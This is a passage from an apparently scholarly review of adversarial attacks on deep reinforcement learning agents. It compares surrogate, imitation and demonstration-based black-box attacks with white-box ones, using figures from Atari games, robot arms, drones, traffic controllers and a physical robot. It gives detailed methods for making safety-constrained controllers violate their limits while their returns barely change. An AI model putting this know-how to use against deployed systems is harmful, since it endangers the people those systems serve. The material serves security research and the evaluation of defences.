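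The same one-sidedness does appear when only the observations change. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked robot arms that perform three tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). The arms learn by behaviour cloning, imitating recorded human demonstrations without any reward, so they are not reinforcement learning agents. But they choose actions step by step from images, as the Atari agents do, and the experiment includes conditions that the reinforcement learning studies lack.

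The attack computes a single perturbation in advance and adds it to every camera image, with ε = 0.0625, or 16 levels of grey. On the Square task, a plain behaviour cloning agent had a success rate of 64% under random noise, but only 4% under a perturbation computed on a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it over many steps. A perturbation computed on the behaviour cloning agent left the diffusion policy with a success rate of 93%, compared with 96% under random noise.

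### What the seed, the algorithm and the architecture cost

A surrogate can differ from the victim in its random starting weights (the seed), training data, algorithm and architecture. Among these studies, the two differ least in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). Behzadan and Munir trained a DQN on Pong, then trained a second DQN with a similar architecture on the first one's stored experience. More than 70% of the perturbations computed on the first network also affected the second. They tested single frames rather than whole games, so this figure is not the share of damage retained.

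A real attacker's surrogate collects its own experience, as the surrogates did in Huang and colleagues' same-algorithm condition. Attacks computed on those surrogates did less damage than attacks computed with the victim's own weights. Damage fell further when the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm. Since all the agents had the same architecture, this additional loss is due to the algorithm alone. Huang and colleagues gave no figures for either loss.

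Kalra and colleagues did. The table shows the success rate of their diffusion policy under perturbations from different sources.

| Task | No attack | Victim's own weights | Same algorithm, trained separately | Four other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 47% | 97% | 99–100% |
| Can | 97% | 0% | 0% | 31–88% |
| Square | 96% | 1% | 12% | 87–93% |

When damage is measured by success rate instead of return, the surrogate trained with the victim's algorithm retains 88% of the white-box damage on Square, while those trained with other algorithms retain between 3% and 9%. Knowing the algorithm therefore helps the attacker on Square far more than also knowing the weights. On Lift, the weights matter more, because separate training alone removes about 94% of the damage and changing the algorithm can remove little more. Lift is the easiest of the three tasks and can be completed with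 clumsy movements, which may be why a slightly weakened perturbation no longer causes failures.

The "algorithm" column also includes differences in network architecture. All five methods process images with the same standard network (ResNet-18), but the part after it ranges from a few plain layers to a transformer. The percentages also have some sampling error, since each transfer result is based on 60 or 90 episodes.

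An attacker who correctly guesses the victim's algorithm could still do better with a surrogate trained by a different one. Another victim in this study was a recurrent policy, which carries a memory from step to step. On the Can task, it still succeeded 48% of the time when the perturbation was computed on another recurrent policy, but only 11% of the time when it was computed on the diffusion policy.

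The cost of the architecture is the hardest to isolate. Huang and colleagues never varied it, and He and colleagues always varied it together with the algorithm. One of their pairings comes close to a separate test: the A2C surrogate against the A3C victim on Pong. A2C is essentially A3C with its parallel learners synchronised, so the two agents differ mainly in architecture and seed. If the algorithm were the main obstacle, FGSM should have transferred better to A3C than to the others. It retained about 2% of its damage, no more than against TRPO or PPO and less than against DQN. This suggests that a different architecture can be enough to defeat FGSM even when the algorithms nearly match, but a different seed could have had the same effect. (Xiao and colleagues, whose attacks rely mainly on queries, also compared surrogates with matching and different architectures.)

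A transferred attack may also have to perturb the agent more often. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes attacks computed on A2C agents that sharply lowered the returns of agents trained with other algorithms, but only when the attacker perturbed more of the steps.

### Why a perturbation works on one network and not another

He and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. The surrogate's gradients may not match how the victim makes decisions, and the perturbations may overfit the surrogate by exploiting peculiarities the victim does not have.

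A linear model makes the first reason precise. Suppose the victim's output is w·s and the surrogate's is v·s. FGSM on the surrogate sets δᵢ = ε · sign(vᵢ), which changes the victim's output by

ε · Σ wᵢ · sign(vᵢ) = (2p − 1) · ε · Σ |wᵢ|

Here p is the share of the victim's total weight, Σ|wᵢ|, that lies on inputs where w and v have the same sign. The transferred attack is as strong as the white-box attack when p = 1 and has no effect when p = 0.5. When p = 0.55, it produces 10% of the white-box change, so the attacker would need ten times the budget to match the white-box attack.

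A tenth of the white-box change is still far more than noise achieves. If all the weights are equally large, random signs typically produce 1/√n of the white-box change, where n is the number of inputs. An Atari agent has 28,224 inputs, so noise would produce 1/168 of the change, or 0.6%. A surrogate that agrees with the victim only slightly more often than chance would therefore be about 17 times as effective as noise. Real policies are not linear, but this linear model fits Huang and colleagues' finding that transfer between algorithms works better at larger budgets.

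It also suggests another reason for their ℓ1 result. An ℓ∞ perturbation changes every pixel, including thousands in the background where the sign of the gradient may vary from one training run to another. An ℓ1 perturbation changes only the inputs that most affect the surrogate's output. In Pong these are probably around the ball and the paddles, which any competent agent has to track, so the two agents' gradient signs should agree more often there.

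In Pong experiments by He and colleagues, FGSM, the quickest of their gradient attacks, transferred worst, while EDGE, which refines each perturbation over many optimisation steps, retained 74–83% of its damage. If overfitting were the main cause of the lost damage, the opposite should happen, because an attack that optimises longer against the surrogate should depend more on that surrogate's peculiarities. But EDGE's perturbations were also larger by mean squared error, so it may have transferred better because it changed the images more. The Pong results therefore give little support to overfitting as the main cause, though they do not rule it out.

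Learning perturbations over many frames may partly explain AAT's high shares, since a pattern that works across thousands of situations might depend less on the surrogate's exact gradient in any one of them. Kalra and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Their perturbation never changes, so it also has to work on every frame, but on Square it had almost no effect when transferred from four other algorithms to the diffusion policy.

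When perturbations transfer, the agents presumably have something in common, perhaps the visual features they rely on, their architecture or the behaviour the task requires. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found some support for the last of these. Perturbations that lowered the surrogate's value estimate, or disturbed how decisively it chose between actions, transferred best, while those that disturbed the consistency of its internal predictions transferred worst. Any agent that performs the task has to estimate which situations are good, whereas the internal predictions are specific to each model. Fan and colleagues, who attack safe controllers using recorded episodes, found that recordings of a different agent on the same task worked almost as well as the victim's own, with a median cost ratio of 1.03.

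A common architecture and common data are evidently not enough for an attack to transfer. Kalra and colleagues' agents used the same type of image network and learned the same tasks from human demonstrations, but attacks transferred to the diffusion policy on Square only when the surrogate was another diffusion policy. They do not determine whether visual features, architecture, training objective or behaviour explains the transfer they found. Finding out would require surrogates that each differ from the victim in only one of these respects, tested against the same victim over a range of budgets.

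## How much can an attacker recover by copying the victim's behaviour?

A surrogate that learns the task on its own may prefer different actions from the victim. An imitation attack reduces this mismatch by training a copy directly on the victim's behaviour. The attacker records observations and actions (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), … while the victim works undisturbed, then adjusts the weights φ of a new network π̂ to minimise

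L(φ) = − Σₜ log π̂(aₜ | sₜ; φ)

Training the copy is ordinary classification, with the victim's action as the label. The loss is small when the copy gives that action a high probability. For continuous actions such as joint torques, the attacker instead uses regression to minimise the squared difference between the copy's action and the victim's. As in any transfer attack, the attacker then uses FGSM or PGD to compute a perturbation on the copy and adds it to the victim's observations.

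A copy can predict the victim's actions almost perfectly and still give poor gradients. Suppose both networks are linear and one pixel has the same value in every recorded frame. That pixel adds only a constant to the victim's output, so the recordings contain no information about the victim's weight on it, and the copy's weight stays near its random starting value. FGSM still changes the pixel by the full ε, but in the right direction only about half the time. Much of a Pong frame is background that hardly changes, so this could affect thousands of pixels.

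### Eavesdropping without the environment

Inkawhich and colleagues tested their eavesdroppers, who cannot run the environment, against DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They compared the eavesdroppers with an attacker using a surrogate agent trained in the victim's environment.

| Signals intercepted | Model | What it predicts | Damage compared with the surrogate |
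|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | "Psychic" | The next frame | Usually less, but about equal in Breakout |
| Observations and rewards | "Assessor" | The discounted reward still to come | Usually needs a larger budget for the same damage |
| Observations and actions | "Imitator" | The victim's action | About equal in all four games |

These attackers had plenty of data. They collected 100,000 examples of the victim's play at a time, trained the imitator on them for 30 passes, and repeated this until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. The imitator's network was smaller than the victims', so its success did not depend on knowing their architecture. Inkawhich and colleagues tested five perturbation budgets under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and averaged each result over ten episodes.

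FGSM needs a reference answer to move the output away from. The imitator can use its own top-rated action, but the psychic and the assessor, which predict frames and rewards respectively, output plain numbers. Comparing such an output with itself gives a loss of zero and no gradient, so Inkawhich and colleagues used the output plus a small constant as the reference. If the constant is positive, raising the loss pushes the output down. The assessor's perturbation then lowers its estimate of the situation's value, and the psychic's makes the predicted frame darker. Neither perturbation targets the victim's action, so they can only work if the model and the victim rely on similar features of the image.

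Breakout fits this explanation. It has no opponent, so the next frame depends almost entirely on the current one and the victim's action. A psychic that predicts the paddle's next position has in effect learned to predict that action. In Seaquest, the psychic also has to predict how the fish will move, which the victim does not control.

The surrogate attack, which Inkawhich and colleagues call an upper bound, is itself a transfer attack, because the surrogate has the victim's architecture and training algorithm but not its weights. If the surrogate attack did only half the damage of a white-box attack, an imitator that matched it would also do only half. They did not run the attack with the victim's own weights, so their results show that copying can replace access to the environment but don't show that it can replace access to the weights.

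They also tried an iterative attack, which did no better than single-step FGSM. They suspect that the extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to the model that produced it. This result supports the overfitting explanation for transfer losses more than He and colleagues' Pong results do.

### Is a copy more useful than random noise?

Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker 500 recorded episodes and no access to the environment. Their copy of the victim is a sequence-to-sequence network that predicts the next action, or the next ten, from the current observation and the recent history of observations and actions. For DQN victims, it predicted the next action correctly 93% of the time in CartPole, 86% in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. But perturbations computed on these copies were barely more effective than Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 norm.

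Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacks became weaker as an episode went on. They attribute this to a known problem in imitation learning. The recordings show only how the victim behaves when it is playing well, so the copy predicts poorly once an attack has pushed the victim into unfamiliar situations. The attacker also cannot tell which of the victim's unused actions would be most harmful, since the recordings never show their consequences.

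Their victims were also unusually sensitive to noise. In Pong, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.8 made the agent fail, whichever method produced it. Spread evenly over an 84 × 84 frame, this changes each pixel by about 0.0095, or between two and three levels of grey. Kos and Song's A3C agent played nearly as well with added noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.02, which is slightly stronger per pixel. Its play deteriorated badly only once the upper limit reached 0.05, while FGSM defeated the same agent with much smaller perturbations.

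*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares noise with white-box attacks at equal budgets. The gap between them shows how much an attack computed on a copy of the victim could improve on noise. The white-box attack in the table below is MAD, computed with ten steps of PGD.

| Game and victim | ε | No attack | Random noise | White-box MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
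| Pong, DQN | 0.004 | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21.0 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.008 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders, DQN | 0.012 | 509 | 217 | 172 |
| Space Invaders, A2C | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 140 |
| BeamRider, DQN | 0.014 | 2,252 | 976 | 211 |
| BeamRider, A2C | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 416 |

On Space Invaders, noise did 87% as much damage to the DQN agent as the white-box attack did, so an attacker using the same attack on a perfect copy of the agent would have done little more damage than noise. A stronger white-box attack in the same study reduced that agent's score to 0. On Pong, noise did almost no damage. The effect of noise depends as much on the victim as on the game. In BeamRider, a shooting game, noise of the same size reduced the DQN agent's return by 57% and the A2C agent's by 2%. Zhao and colleagues' result therefore does not hold for every victim, but their demand for a noise baseline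 is justified.

Inkawhich and colleagues first ran their own noise test and found that small uniform noise seriously hurt ordinary Atari agents. They suggest that these agents overfit because Atari frames contain none of the noise or changes in lighting found in natural images. They then trained new victims with uniform noise added to the frames and used only these agents in their main experiments, so it is unlikely that their imitator-based attack worked merely by adding noise.

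The hardening also makes the two studies hard to compare. Noise disrupted Zhao and colleagues' ordinary agents so easily that good gradients added little, whereas Inkawhich and colleagues' agents had learned to cope with noise but not with targeted changes. Kos and Song found that retraining on noise can also protect an agent against some FGSM perturbations, so an imitator might need a smaller budget against an ordinary agent than against a hardened one. The attackers also had different data, and Zhao and colleagues allowed changes only to the newest frame, not to earlier frames still in the victim's memory.

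### How many recordings does the attacker need?

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, varied the number of recorded steps of the victim's behaviour in CartPole. Their attacker used deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which first trains a Q network on the recordings and penalises it unless it rates the victim's action above the others by a margin. The network then keeps learning by trial and error in a replica of the environment, so this attacker has rewards and an environment as well as observations and actions.

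They computed FGSM perturbations on each copy with ε = 0.01 and counted how often these changed the victim's action. The table shows the average number of changed actions per 500-step episode.

| Victim | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 5,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO | 75 | 113 | 174 |

If the victim keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps, 5,000 steps are only ten episodes. That was enough to change about a third of the victim's actions, but one wrong push does little harm while the pole is nearly upright. Behzadan and Hsu do not report the return under these perturbations or compare them with noise.

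They do report returns for a second attack, in which a learned adversary uses the copy's Q values to decide when to interfere and which action to induce. This attack reduced the victims' returns by 478 to 491 points out of a possible 500 while interfering at only six to eleven steps per episode. However, they assumed that every perturbation makes the victim take the chosen action. The result shows that even 1,000 recorded steps can be enough to find the critical moments, but it doesn't show that the attacker could compute perturbations that work at those moments.

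### How close does copying come to a white-box attack?

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tests a snooping attack, of the type Inkawhich and colleagues introduced, on PPO agents that control simulated robots. The noise, the snooping attack and the white-box attacks all have the same budget, ε = 0.07 for Hopper and 0.15 for the other robots.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Snooping | White-box MAD | White-box two-stage |
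|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 5,528 | 3,978 | 1,648 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 2,850 | 1,833 | 1,869 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 4,275 | 1,266 | 902 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 5,336 | 1,968 | 1,799 | −315 |

The snooping attack's retained share measured against MAD is 45% on Ant and 90–103% on the other three robots. Against the two-stage attack, its share is only 28% on Ant, 46% on Hopper, 71% on Walker2d and 69% on HalfCheetah. Subtracting the noise baseline lowers these to 24%, 37%, 70% and 60%, respectively.

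The two-stage attacker first trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then uses the victim's weights to find perturbations that make the victim act like that policy. It therefore has access to the environment as well as the weights, and some of the difference comes from its better goal rather than better gradients. The snooping family also includes attacks that never record the victim's actions, so the shares are not specific to attackers that imitate the victim.

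In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) better isolate the effect of having the victims' gradients. They attack teams of agents in 22 tasks, which involve gathering food on a grid, moving shelves in a warehouse, and fighting battles in the video game StarCraft. Their white-box and imitation attacks both try to make each agent's preferred action less likely, but the white-box attack uses the victims' weights, while the imitation attack uses a copy trained on 5,000 steps. They also set a demanding baseline by testing several kinds of random noise and reporting whichever does the most damage at each budget.

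The returns appear only as curves, so the exact shares are not available, but the imitation attack clearly fell short of the white-box attack on two StarCraft maps. On those maps, an attack called Misalign, which records only observations, came very close to the white-box attack and did more damage than the imitation attack at many budgets. Misalign trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then searches for perturbations that make the predictions as wrong as possible. The aim is to make teammates perceive the same battle differently so that they fail to coordinate, for example by firing at different enemies.

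Their second attack adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's observation, without reading the observation. The patterns for any two agents are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products sum to zero. In the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, this attack often did as much damage as the imitation attack. The copies of the victims may have been poor, since they were trained on only 5,000 steps, a small fraction of what Inkawhich and colleagues' imitators learned from. Still, the result shows that an attack can look effective even if the attacker has learned nothing about the victim.

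Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, test an attack that combines copies of the victim agents with a learned adversary. At each step, the adversary picks one agent and a harmful action for it, and the attack uses gradients from that agent's copy to compute a perturbation meant to make the agent take that action. On one StarCraft map, the attack lowered the team's return from 20 to 9.02, while random noise on every agent lowered it to 9.36. On a map with 27 agents, noise did slightly more damage, leaving a return of 13.19 compared with 13.87 for the attack.

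The noise had a considerable advantage because it affected the whole team and its largest changes were at least twice as big. The copies therefore seem to make the attack more efficient, though some of the improvement comes from the adversary's choice of agent and action. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not repeat the attack with the victims' own weights, so it remains unknown how much effectiveness the attack loses by using copies.

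A copy came closest to matching a white-box attack in Saleh and colleagues' phantom-car attack on a traffic-light controller. With up to ten phantom cars per lane, the average waiting time rose from 5.2 seconds to 16.4 under perturbations computed with the copy, and to 17.0 under perturbations computed with the controller's own weights. The copy therefore retained 95% of the white-box attack's increase in waiting time.

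This result reflects the restriction on the attacker more than the quality of the copy. The attacker can only lengthen its own two queues, so it already knows the direction of the perturbation and gains little from a gradient. In a separate set of runs, always reporting the longest permitted queue raised the waiting time to 17.5 seconds, compared with 15.4 for the copy and 9.8 for phantom queues of random length. A more accurate copy, trained on the full observation, raised it to 16.7 seconds. With twenty phantom cars per lane, the less accurate copy raised the waiting time slightly more than the accurate one, to 27.2 seconds compared with 26.7.

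A white-box attacker who could change every input in either direction raised the waiting time to 56.4 seconds. Saleh and colleagues did not test an attack using the copy under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the increase depends on access to the victim's weights.

### What actions, rewards and the environment add

In Inkawhich and colleagues' experiments, recorded actions were the most useful addition to observations, since the imitator did more damage than the psychic in three of the four games and matched it in Breakout. Misalign succeeds without recorded actions, but it depends on disagreement between teammates, which cannot arise with a single agent.

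Rewards were a less useful source of gradients than actions, but they help the attacker choose when to attack. Inkawhich and colleagues combined two models to do this. One predicts the next frame for each action the victim could take, and the assessor estimates the value of each predicted frame. The attacker perturbs the observation only when these values differ widely, which means the choice of action matters. Using the imitator's gradients, an attack timed this way did markedly more damage than one at random steps, but less than one that used a surrogate for both timing and gradients. The eavesdropper has seen the results of only one policy, while the surrogate tried many actions during training and learned which ones led to losses.

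Access to the environment addresses the same weakness, because the copy can then encounter situations missing from the recordings. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) first identified the victim's training algorithm from its sequence of actions, then used the same algorithm to train a copy through generative adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a second network is trained to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the victim's, and the copy earns reward when that network mistakes its behaviour for the victim's. In CartPole, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the PPO victim's in 97% of states. Another agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved quite differently.

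On Pong, perturbations computed on such copies changed the victim's action more often than perturbations computed on agents trained with other algorithms. But the copies both imitated the victim and shared its algorithm, so an ordinary surrogate trained with the same algorithm might have done equally well. The perturbation budget was also large (ε = 0.15, or 38 grey levels), and success again meant a changed action rather than a lower return.

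Some surrogates learn from data other than the victim's recorded actions. Xiao and colleagues' imitation attack uses the victim's Q values, and Fan and colleagues' attack uses safe demonstrations.

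## Can recorded demonstrations replace access to the victim?

An imitation attacker records the victim to predict what it will do, whereas Fan and colleagues use recordings mainly to find out what the victim avoids. Their victims learned from a safety cost as well as a reward, so recordings of them contain indirect evidence of what the cost penalises. If a car earns reward for driving fast but never exceeds a certain speed, the cost probably penalises going faster. The attacker needs its 20 recordings for this evidence because its matching environment provides the task's rewards but not the safety cost.

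### From recordings to a perturbation

The attacker first has to recover the safety rule, using a method called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as alternating between two training steps. The first trains a policy, the learner, to earn as much reward as it can without breaking the current guess at the rule. The second improves the guess by comparing the learner's behaviour with the recordings. The initial guess contains no rule, so the learner speeds. Because the recorded agent does not, the next guess penalises speeding, and the learner has to find another way to earn reward.

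The guess is a neural network c that gives each situation a score, with higher scores for situations that look more forbidden. If C(π) is the total score that policy π collects in an episode, the attacker updates the network to

ĉ = argmax over c of Σⱼ [ C(πⱼ) − C(π_victim) ] − R(c)

The sum runs over all the learners trained so far, and R(c) penalises large weights to prevent overfitting. The best score is therefore high for the learners and low for the victim. When training ends, the attacker keeps the score ĉ and uses the last learner π̂ as its surrogate for the victim. The attacker also trains a third network, f̂, on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.

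During the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation that leads to the most forbidden next state:

maximise ĉ( f̂( s, π̂(s + δ) ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of three factors:

( ∂π̂/∂s )ᵀ · ( ∂f̂/∂a )ᵀ · ∇ĉ

Suppose a car is driving close to a boundary on its right. The rightmost factor, ∇ĉ, gives the change in the next state that raises the score most, here a move to the right. The next factor, ∂f̂/∂a, gives the change in action that produces this move, and ∂π̂/∂s gives the change in the observation that makes the surrogate choose this action. An attacker with the actor's weights could replace only ∂π̂/∂s with its exact value. The other two factors describe the task, and the actor's weights do not contain them in any usable form.

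An earlier version of the paper, *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, includes a proof that if ĉ is within ξ of the true cost everywhere, any state and action that ĉ scores above η have a true cost above η − ξ. The proof is simple, but the condition is hard to meet, because recordings of safe behaviour contain few unsafe situations to learn from. The guarantee also applies to the perturbed state s + δ, which is what the victim sees, not the environment's actual state.

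### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues tested the attack in five simulated environments, with three budgets in each and 50 episodes per budget. One environment is MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In the other four, a car or a drone either circles or travels along a corridor. They counted the steps on which the victim broke the rule, out of at most 1,001 in MetaDrive and 300 elsewhere.

| Environment | Violation | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest budget | Cost at largest budget |
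|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Driving faster than 10 km/h | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | Leaving the corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | Leaving the corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |

In MetaDrive, the victim's return never fell by more than 4%, so an operator watching only the return would probably have missed the attack.

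The attack caused a higher cost than every kind of random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of environment and budget. It also did better than both of the attacks that use the victim's critics in 7 of the 15, including all three in MetaDrive. Those two attacks, which Liu and colleagues devised, follow the victim's own estimates of future cost or reward and also use the actor's weights. (The attacks took different numbers of optimisation steps, so the comparison is not quite even.)

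The three cases where the attack failed to beat noise were CarRun at ε = 0.05 and DroneRun at ε = 0.05 and 0.10. On DroneRun at 0.10, uniform noise was more effective than the attack, which uses three networks. The attack caused an average cost of 65.6, while noise caused 128.8 in a separate set of 20 episodes.

A further experiment helps to explain the failure. To test how much the recovered score matters, Fan and colleagues ran the attack at ε = 0.10 with the victim's own actor in place of the surrogate. Comparing the results with those of the ordinary attack shows how the same method performs with and without the actor's weights. The white-box and noise figures are averages over 20 episodes, and the others are averages over 50.

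| Task | Uniform noise | Surrogate's gradients | Victim's gradients | Retained share | Share after subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 | 96% | 94% |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 83% | 68% |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 63% | 55% |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 | 25% | Below zero |

Having the victim's weights barely helped this attacker on CarCircle but quadrupled the damage on DroneRun. The recovered score worked well on DroneRun once the attacker had the victim's gradients, so the surrogate probably caused the attack to fail without them.

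The attack also depends on the score. Fan and colleagues retrained the score with the labels "victim" and "learner" shuffled, so that it no longer held any information about the rule. Even with the victim's gradients, the attack then caused a cost of only 52.8 on CarCircle and 14.9 on DroneCircle, not much more than noise. On DroneRun, it caused a lower cost than noise (83.9).

An attacker could skip recovering the rule and push the victim towards any state that is unusual in the recordings. Fan and colleagues tried three measures of unusualness, still using the surrogate and the dynamics model. At ε = 0.10, the best of them caused a cost of 62.6 on CarCircle, 32.3 on CarRun and 17.8 on DroneCircle, compared with 96.8, 58.5 and 43.2 for the recovered rule. The recovered rule did better in 9 of the 12 combinations outside MetaDrive, and the other three were the same ones in which it lost to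 noise. An attacker can therefore do much of the damage on CarCircle without knowing the rule, but learning it clearly helps.

### One robot at two levels of access

Researchers seldom run the same attack on a physical robot both with and without the victim's weights. Fan and colleagues did, using a small wheeled robot that drives around an indoor track. Its policy receives 130 numbers, of which 128 are a compressed version of the camera image and the other two are the measured speed and turning rate. The attacker changes each number by up to 0.1. They did not try to fool the camera itself, so the attacker would need to have already broken into the robot's perception software.

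Each run, or segment, lasts up to 300 steps. The cost is the percentage of steps on which the robot drives or turns too fast or has already left the track. The test compares the demonstration-based attack with a version of MAD that maximises the squared difference between the victim's usual action and its action under attack. Both attacks use the same surrogate when they lack the victim's weights.

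| Attack | Source of gradients | Segments | Left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 0 | 9.0% |
| Uniform noise | – | 5 | 0 | 8.0% |
| MAD | Victim | 5 | 5 | 83.9% |
| MAD | Surrogate | 10 | 4 | 34.7% |
| Demonstration-based | Victim | 5 | 5 | 81.9% |
| Demonstration-based | Surrogate | 19 | 17 | 65.2% |

After subtracting the 9.0% loss that occurs without an attack, MAD retains about 34% (25.7/74.9) and the demonstration-based attack retains about 77% (56.2/72.9). Noise had no measurable effect on this robot, so correcting for it changes each figure by at most about a percentage point.

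Although the samples are small, the loss for MAD is statistically significant (p = 0.005). The loss of 16.8 percentage points for the demonstration-based attack is not (p = 0.24), but with only five white-box segments, this does not rule out a benefit from the weights, which may well be about 17 points, or somewhat more or less. Fan and colleagues also pooled the segments from four sessions on two days without alternating between attacks, so a change in the battery or the lighting could have affected one condition more than another.

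The white-box attacks also did nearly the maximum damage possible on this measure, because even a robot that leaves the track quickly drives a few dozen steps first. Doubling the budget to 0.2 increased the damage from the white-box demonstration-based attack only from 81.9% to 88.4%. At a smaller budget, where neither attack reliably forces the robot off the track, the retained share might be lower than 77%.

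The difference between the two attacks is more certain than the exact shares. They did equally well with the victim's gradients, but with the surrogate's gradients the demonstration-based attack caused nearly twice the cost of MAD (p = 0.007). A second version of MAD, run on the surrogate for 15 segments, caused a cost of only 30.8%. How much an attacker loses without the weights therefore depends heavily on what it is trying to make the victim do. An attack guided by the victim's own cost critic reached only 22.5%, so a better objective can matter more than better access.

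### Whose demonstrations does the attacker need?

The attacks so far used recordings of the victim itself. To find out whether the recordings must come from the victim, Fan and colleagues trained several agents independently on each of the four car and drone tasks, then used recordings of one agent, the donor, to attack another. The median cost ratio of 1.03 mentioned earlier comes from 11 such pairs, each tested at three budgets.

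Attacks using the donors' recordings beat random noise in 25 of the 33 tests, compared with 19 for those using the victims' own. Most of the variation came from tasks where the method is unreliable anyway. On CarCircle, where it works well, the two sources of data gave costs within 12.5 of each other in all 12 tests. On CarRun, the attacker failed to recover the rule from the victims' own recordings but succeeded with a donor's, which raised the cost at ε = 0.10 from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0.0 to 129.8 for another. The CarRun agents break the rule on only about one step in 2,000, so their recordings may contain too little information near the limit. On DroneRun, the attack failed in one direction for one pair of agents.

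The victim's own data therefore had little or no special value for this attack. The attacker mostly learns the task's safety rule from the recordings, and can learn it from recordings of any agent that obeys the rule. Keeping a deployed robot's logs secret would protect it only if nobody could record another safe agent doing the same job. If the rule is public, as a speed limit is, an attacker might be able to write the score by hand and need even fewer recordings.

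This does not extend to imitation attacks, which are meant to copy one particular victim. Fan and colleagues also did not test donors that had learned a different task or driven a vehicle with different dynamics. The attacker still needs a matching environment, which could be much harder to obtain than 20 recordings.

The owner of the recordings could also spoil them before release. Fan and colleagues added noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replaced a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. This reduced the attack's damage on DroneCircle in 14 of 15 tests, to between 15% and 70% of its former level, but also made the recordings much less useful for legitimate imitation learning. The damage changed little on CarCircle. On DroneRun at the two smaller budgets, the spoiled recordings made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as damaging, even though spoiling generally made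 the surrogates less accurate.

### Victims trained to resist

Fan and colleagues also attacked six hardened versions of the victims on three of the tasks. Liu and colleagues had trained three of these versions under attack or noise. The other three used regularisation, which trains a victim to keep its action probabilities nearly the same when an observation changes slightly. The attacker recorded new demonstrations and retrained its networks for each hardened victim.

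Training victims under attack or noise did not reliably protect them. On CarCircle at ε = 0.10, it reduced the cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the demonstration-based attack still caused a cost of 65 to 72, compared with 96.8 for the ordinary victim. On DroneRun, victims trained this way did worse than the ordinary one, with costs of 108 to 259 compared with 65.6. Testing them only with noise would have made them look much safer than they were.

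Regularisation worked better. The most resistant victim on CarCircle had a cost of 0.8 under the demonstration-based attack and 7.5 when the attacker used the victim's gradients. The demonstration-based attack therefore retained at most 11% of the gradient-based attack's effect, down from 96% against the ordinary victim on the same task. The absolute gap is still fewer than 7 steps in an episode of 300, because even the gradient-based attack did little damage. On DroneRun, regularisation reduced the return without an attack from 1,137 to 553.

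Cautious behavior can also protect a victim. CarRun agents trained with a different safe-learning algorithm drove more slowly and had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, whether or not the attacker had access to their gradients. At 0.20, the demonstration-based attack resulted in a cost of 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary victim.

### Demonstrations of what the attacker wants

An attacker can also use demonstrations to specify the behavior they want from the victim. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma study this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2024; final version at ICLR 2026), where the attacker wants the victim to perform a different task. For example, the attacker might want a robot arm that has learned to open a window to close it instead. The attacker performs the desired task a few times and makes recordings, which contain no information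 about the victim.

The attacker then trains a learned adversary ν that replaces each true state s with a nearby false one, ŝ. If the victim's policy is π, its behaviour under attack is

(π∘ν)(a|s) = Σ ν(ŝ|s) · π(a|ŝ), summed over all ŝ within the budget

The adversary is trained to make this combined policy match the demonstrations. The training is a form of generative adversarial imitation learning, so the adversary is rewarded when a second network classifies the attacked victim's behaviour as coming from the demonstrations. Like other learned adversaries that treat the victim as part of the environment, this adversary does not need the victim's gradients.

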